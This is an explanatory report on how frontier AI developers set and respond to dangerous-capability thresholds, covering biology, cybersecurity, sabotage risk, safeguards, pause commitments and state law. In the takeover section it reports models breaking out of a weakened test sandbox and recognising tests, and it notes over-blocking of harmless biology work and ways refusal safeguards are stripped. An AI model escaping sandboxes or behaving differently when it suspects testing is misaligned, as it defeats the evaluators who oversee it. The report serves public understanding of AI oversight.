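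Independence is also hard to guarantee while companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free access to models, which a company could withdraw. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, but it needs a company's cooperation to evaluate a model that exists only on that company's servers. Qualified people are also too few. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

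At Anthropic, outside scrutiny is weaker for biology than for takeover. The company is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

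## Which thresholds have developers declared crossed, and what followed?

Since May 2025, developers have repeatedly added safeguards because a model had reached one of their lower thresholds, or because they could not show that it hadn't. OpenAI has also declared one upper threshold crossed, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra* (2026). No developer in the table has declared that a model crossed an upper biological threshold. Anthropic came closest in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. These are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

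| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's wording | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | CBRN-3 | Could not "confidently rule out" | Stricter misuse and security protections |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, biology and chemistry | "Treat" as High | Safeguards for High at launch |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Early-warning alert for CBRN | "Reached" | Precautionary safeguards |
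| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High, cybersecurity | "Treated" as High | Cyber safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automated AI research | "Does not cross" | A published report on sabotage risk |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | CB-1 | "Treat" as having CB-1 capabilities | Classifiers, access controls, security |
| June 2026 | The same | CB-2 | "Does not cross" | Further biology classifiers, vetted access |
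| June 2026 | The same | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "Is applicable" | An updated assessment of sabotage risk |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | CB-1 | "Treat" as having CB-1 capabilities | The same protections as Opus 4 |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" | Slower development, some work paused |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical, cybersecurity | "Meets" | Limited access, more monitoring |
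| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | CB-1 | "Has CB-1 capabilities" | Vetted access, existing biology safeguards |

Google DeepMind's finding concerned an alert set below its critical capability level, so it was a warning that the model might be getting close to that level. xAI's risk policy of August 2025 set its main numerical limits on behaviour rather than capability. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on the MASK benchmark. A Grok model could therefore gain a dangerous ability without crossing either limit if it usually refused to use that ability.

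### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which adds protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon. It did not claim that the model could do so. Anthropic reported that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work. Jared Kaplan told TIME that in such uncertain cases the company wanted to "bias towards caution", and could lower the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that starting early let the company refine its safeguards before it needed them.

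A developer that makes a precautionary finding treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not will do nothing, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5% will add safeguards. The second rule makes sense when a missed crossing could kill many people and a false alarm mostly costs money and annoys legitimate users.

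It also makes such a finding weak evidence of what the model can do. The 153-person laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4 among its models, found no significant benefit for novices but couldn't exclude a moderate one, so Anthropic's precaution was still reasonable.

Anthropic had treated Mythos 5 and Opus 5 "as having" CB-1 capabilities, but by September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. The firmer wording is not in itself new evidence about novices.

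Anthropic also took a precautionary step on automated AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold, but said that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did not have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold before publishing an argument about misalignment.

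### A takeover-related threshold already met

Anthropic says that its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies to Mythos 5 and some earlier models. Of the declarations on record, this is the closest to a finding about AI takeover, but it doesn't mean that the models intend sabotage or could seize power.

Meeting this threshold mainly requires Anthropic to argue that the risk is acceptable. In June it judged the risk "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Because Fable 5 was available to everyone, Anthropic also had to consider whether the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments.

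In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out the argument as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That limitation became more important with the later release of Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model reached outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

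### Claude Mythos 5 and the border of CB-2

In the June system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but places the model below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. These statements are compatible because the test for CB-2 is whether a model can replace a scarce specialist throughout the work. A model can make a team of specialists faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of them.

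Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that Mythos 5 was near the threshold. Three findings were the strongest evidence that it had crossed. First, in the crop-defence exercise, two teams of non-specialists beat all three teams with specialists. Second, in a prediction test using unpublished data about a harmless virus used in gene therapy, Mythos 5, unlike some earlier models, did no worse when Anthropic gave it potentially misleading training data, which suggested better scientific judgement. Third, several expert testers said that the model had supplied work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

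On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to the model's weak original thinking and poor strategic judgement. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new. It also carried out plans despite flaws it had noticed, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project. These are important failings in a model supposed to replace a world-leading specialist.

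Some of Anthropic's other reasons are weaker. It pointed out that getting the best scientific work from a model takes expertise in both science and AI, but the attacker in CB-2 is a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both. Anthropic also couldn't test the model's biological designs experimentally, which leaves it uncertain whether they would work but doesn't make failure more likely. Its testers also saw the model make errors, but Anthropic expected better supporting software to fix some of them, such as invented citations and a tendency to forget constraints during long sessions.

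The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the revised threshold considers only whether a model substitutes for scarce expertise. The timing adds to this concern, because Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the card. ConductAtlas had described the old version as focused on assisting expert-backed teams. Anthropic now says that Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", so a reader could reasonably conclude that the model met the old wording. Anthropic defends the revision by saying it would not have changed past findings, but that doesn't address Mythos 5, which was a new model.

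Anthropic also used a different burden of proof for each threshold. It said it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence against it. If it had applied the same rule to CB-2, a model "near the border" would probably have counted as crossing that threshold.

The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the successor model probably falls short of CB-2, but finds Anthropic's assessment process too shallow for stronger models. Its reviewers estimate that, in one automated test of biological sequence design, human participants had two to ten times as many resources as the model. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess chemical and biological risks before release, although it had asked them to assess autonomy risks. Their agreement gives some support to Anthropic's conclusion, but they had only the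 public evidence.

### What the biological safeguards did

The finding on CB-2 made little difference to what ordinary users could do, because Anthropic restricted the model anyway. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". For CB-1, it already had classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content), a bug bounty for finding ways around them, and security controls against theft. For Fable 5, it added classifiers that cover much more of biology. When one of these blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers instead.

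That arrangement withholds only the capability the new model has beyond its substitute. At launch the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored below Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test but far above the human experts. The older classifiers against weapons work still apply to the substitute, so the arrangement makes sense if the main worry is that the new model would help with advanced research.

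The first version blocked a lot of harmless work because Anthropic had prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner. *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 then made about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as often as the loosened Fable 5, around 9% of the original blocks remain. Anthropic says the latest safeguards are as robust as before. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests get through to check this, because a fall in blocks could come from fewer false alarms or more misses.

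Safeguards can also fail to cover every user. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers were off for contractors' chats with the models for 11 months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and the figure isn't evidence that any of them misused a model. But Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict because of what it reported, and nobody could have found the gap by testing the public product.

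Anthropic did not promise to protect the model from theft by the most capable attackers. It thought that a determined, sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it didn't believe that such states were making this a priority. The ASL-3 security standard also doesn't cover sophisticated insiders. It originally excluded only those compromised by a state, but Anthropic extended the exclusion to all of them in May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

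Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models even though it found that Mythos 5 did not meet its threshold for automated research. It did this partly to avoid speeding up less careful rivals. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how Anthropic at first planned to alter some of these requests without telling the user. After a strong backlash, it switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback to an older model.

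### The first Critical finding

OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity 25 days after saying that it could not rule this out. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on them when given only a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on an existing benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a test from 20 more recent flaws and asked experts to try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

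After the first announcement, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason in addition to the threshold.

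OpenAI then decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk to allow release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest. It initially limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The threshold delayed the release, but OpenAI didn't say how much remaining risk would have prevented it.

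### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 and dropped the firm commitment in earlier versions to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's abilities required. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's original plan had only partly worked. The thresholds had pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards, including the classifiers against weapons work. But tests often left models in a "zone of ambiguity" between safe and dangerous, and some of the safeguards needed for later models would be hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with published safety goals and regular reports on the risk from all its deployed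 models. In April it also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of those reports.

Anthropic's concern about rivals is valid. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the danger may arrive almost as soon and come from a less careful company. But the promise to pause demanded more of Anthropic than any other in the policy, so it was the best evidence that the company would put safety first even when doing so harmed its business. A later revision states that Anthropic remains "free" to pause whenever it thinks fit, but any company has that freedom, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

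The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised Anthropic for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including aggressive biological filtering and the delay of Mythos, and thezvi accepts that these were substantial. They are good evidence of how Anthropic has behaved so far, but Calvin's complaint is about what the company is committed to doing in future.

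Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have turned parts of these policies into legal duties, but they let developers set the capability thresholds. The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting one, but its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations measures computing power and determines which companies must assess and reduce their risks. The accompanying code of practice lets its signatories define the capability tiers.

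California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that doesn't respond to a crossed threshold as its framework promises can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It may weaken the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

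A company's choice of document for its legal commitments therefore matters. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a list of complaints that thezvi reproduces, Calvin describes the compliance framework as weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal use made only in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the framework that California enforces.

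State duties may not last, since a draft federal bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. Calvin also criticised this bill, which he thinks would make it very hard for the US government to block a dangerous model. Yet the government may not always need a threshold law to act. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, an export-control directive stopped access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after the system card appeared.

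### When the weights are public

Nearly all the safeguards described here depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. If a company publishes the weights, users can run the model without classifiers, identity checks or a fallback to a weaker model. The company can't patch copies people already have against new jailbreaks, or close the account of someone who misuses the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can remove it with further training.

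A developer whose open-weight model reaches a threshold therefore has fewer choices. It can keep the weights private, publish a less capable model, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data. Anthropic treated its precautionary finding about Claude Opus 4 as provisional and could have relaxed the protections later, but a developer that has already published a model's weights can't add protections if it then finds the model is dangerous.

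Evaluators of an open-weight model need to test what users could turn it into. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI further trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version did not reach the High threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, though attackers might still find a more effective method.

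Keeping the weights private doesn't fully contain a model's abilities either. Others can train a new model on its answers, a process called distillation, and the new model may have none of the original's safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale and that its latest protections cut the amount of data collected by 90–99%. Someone who would otherwise have collected ten million answers would still get between 100,000 and one million.
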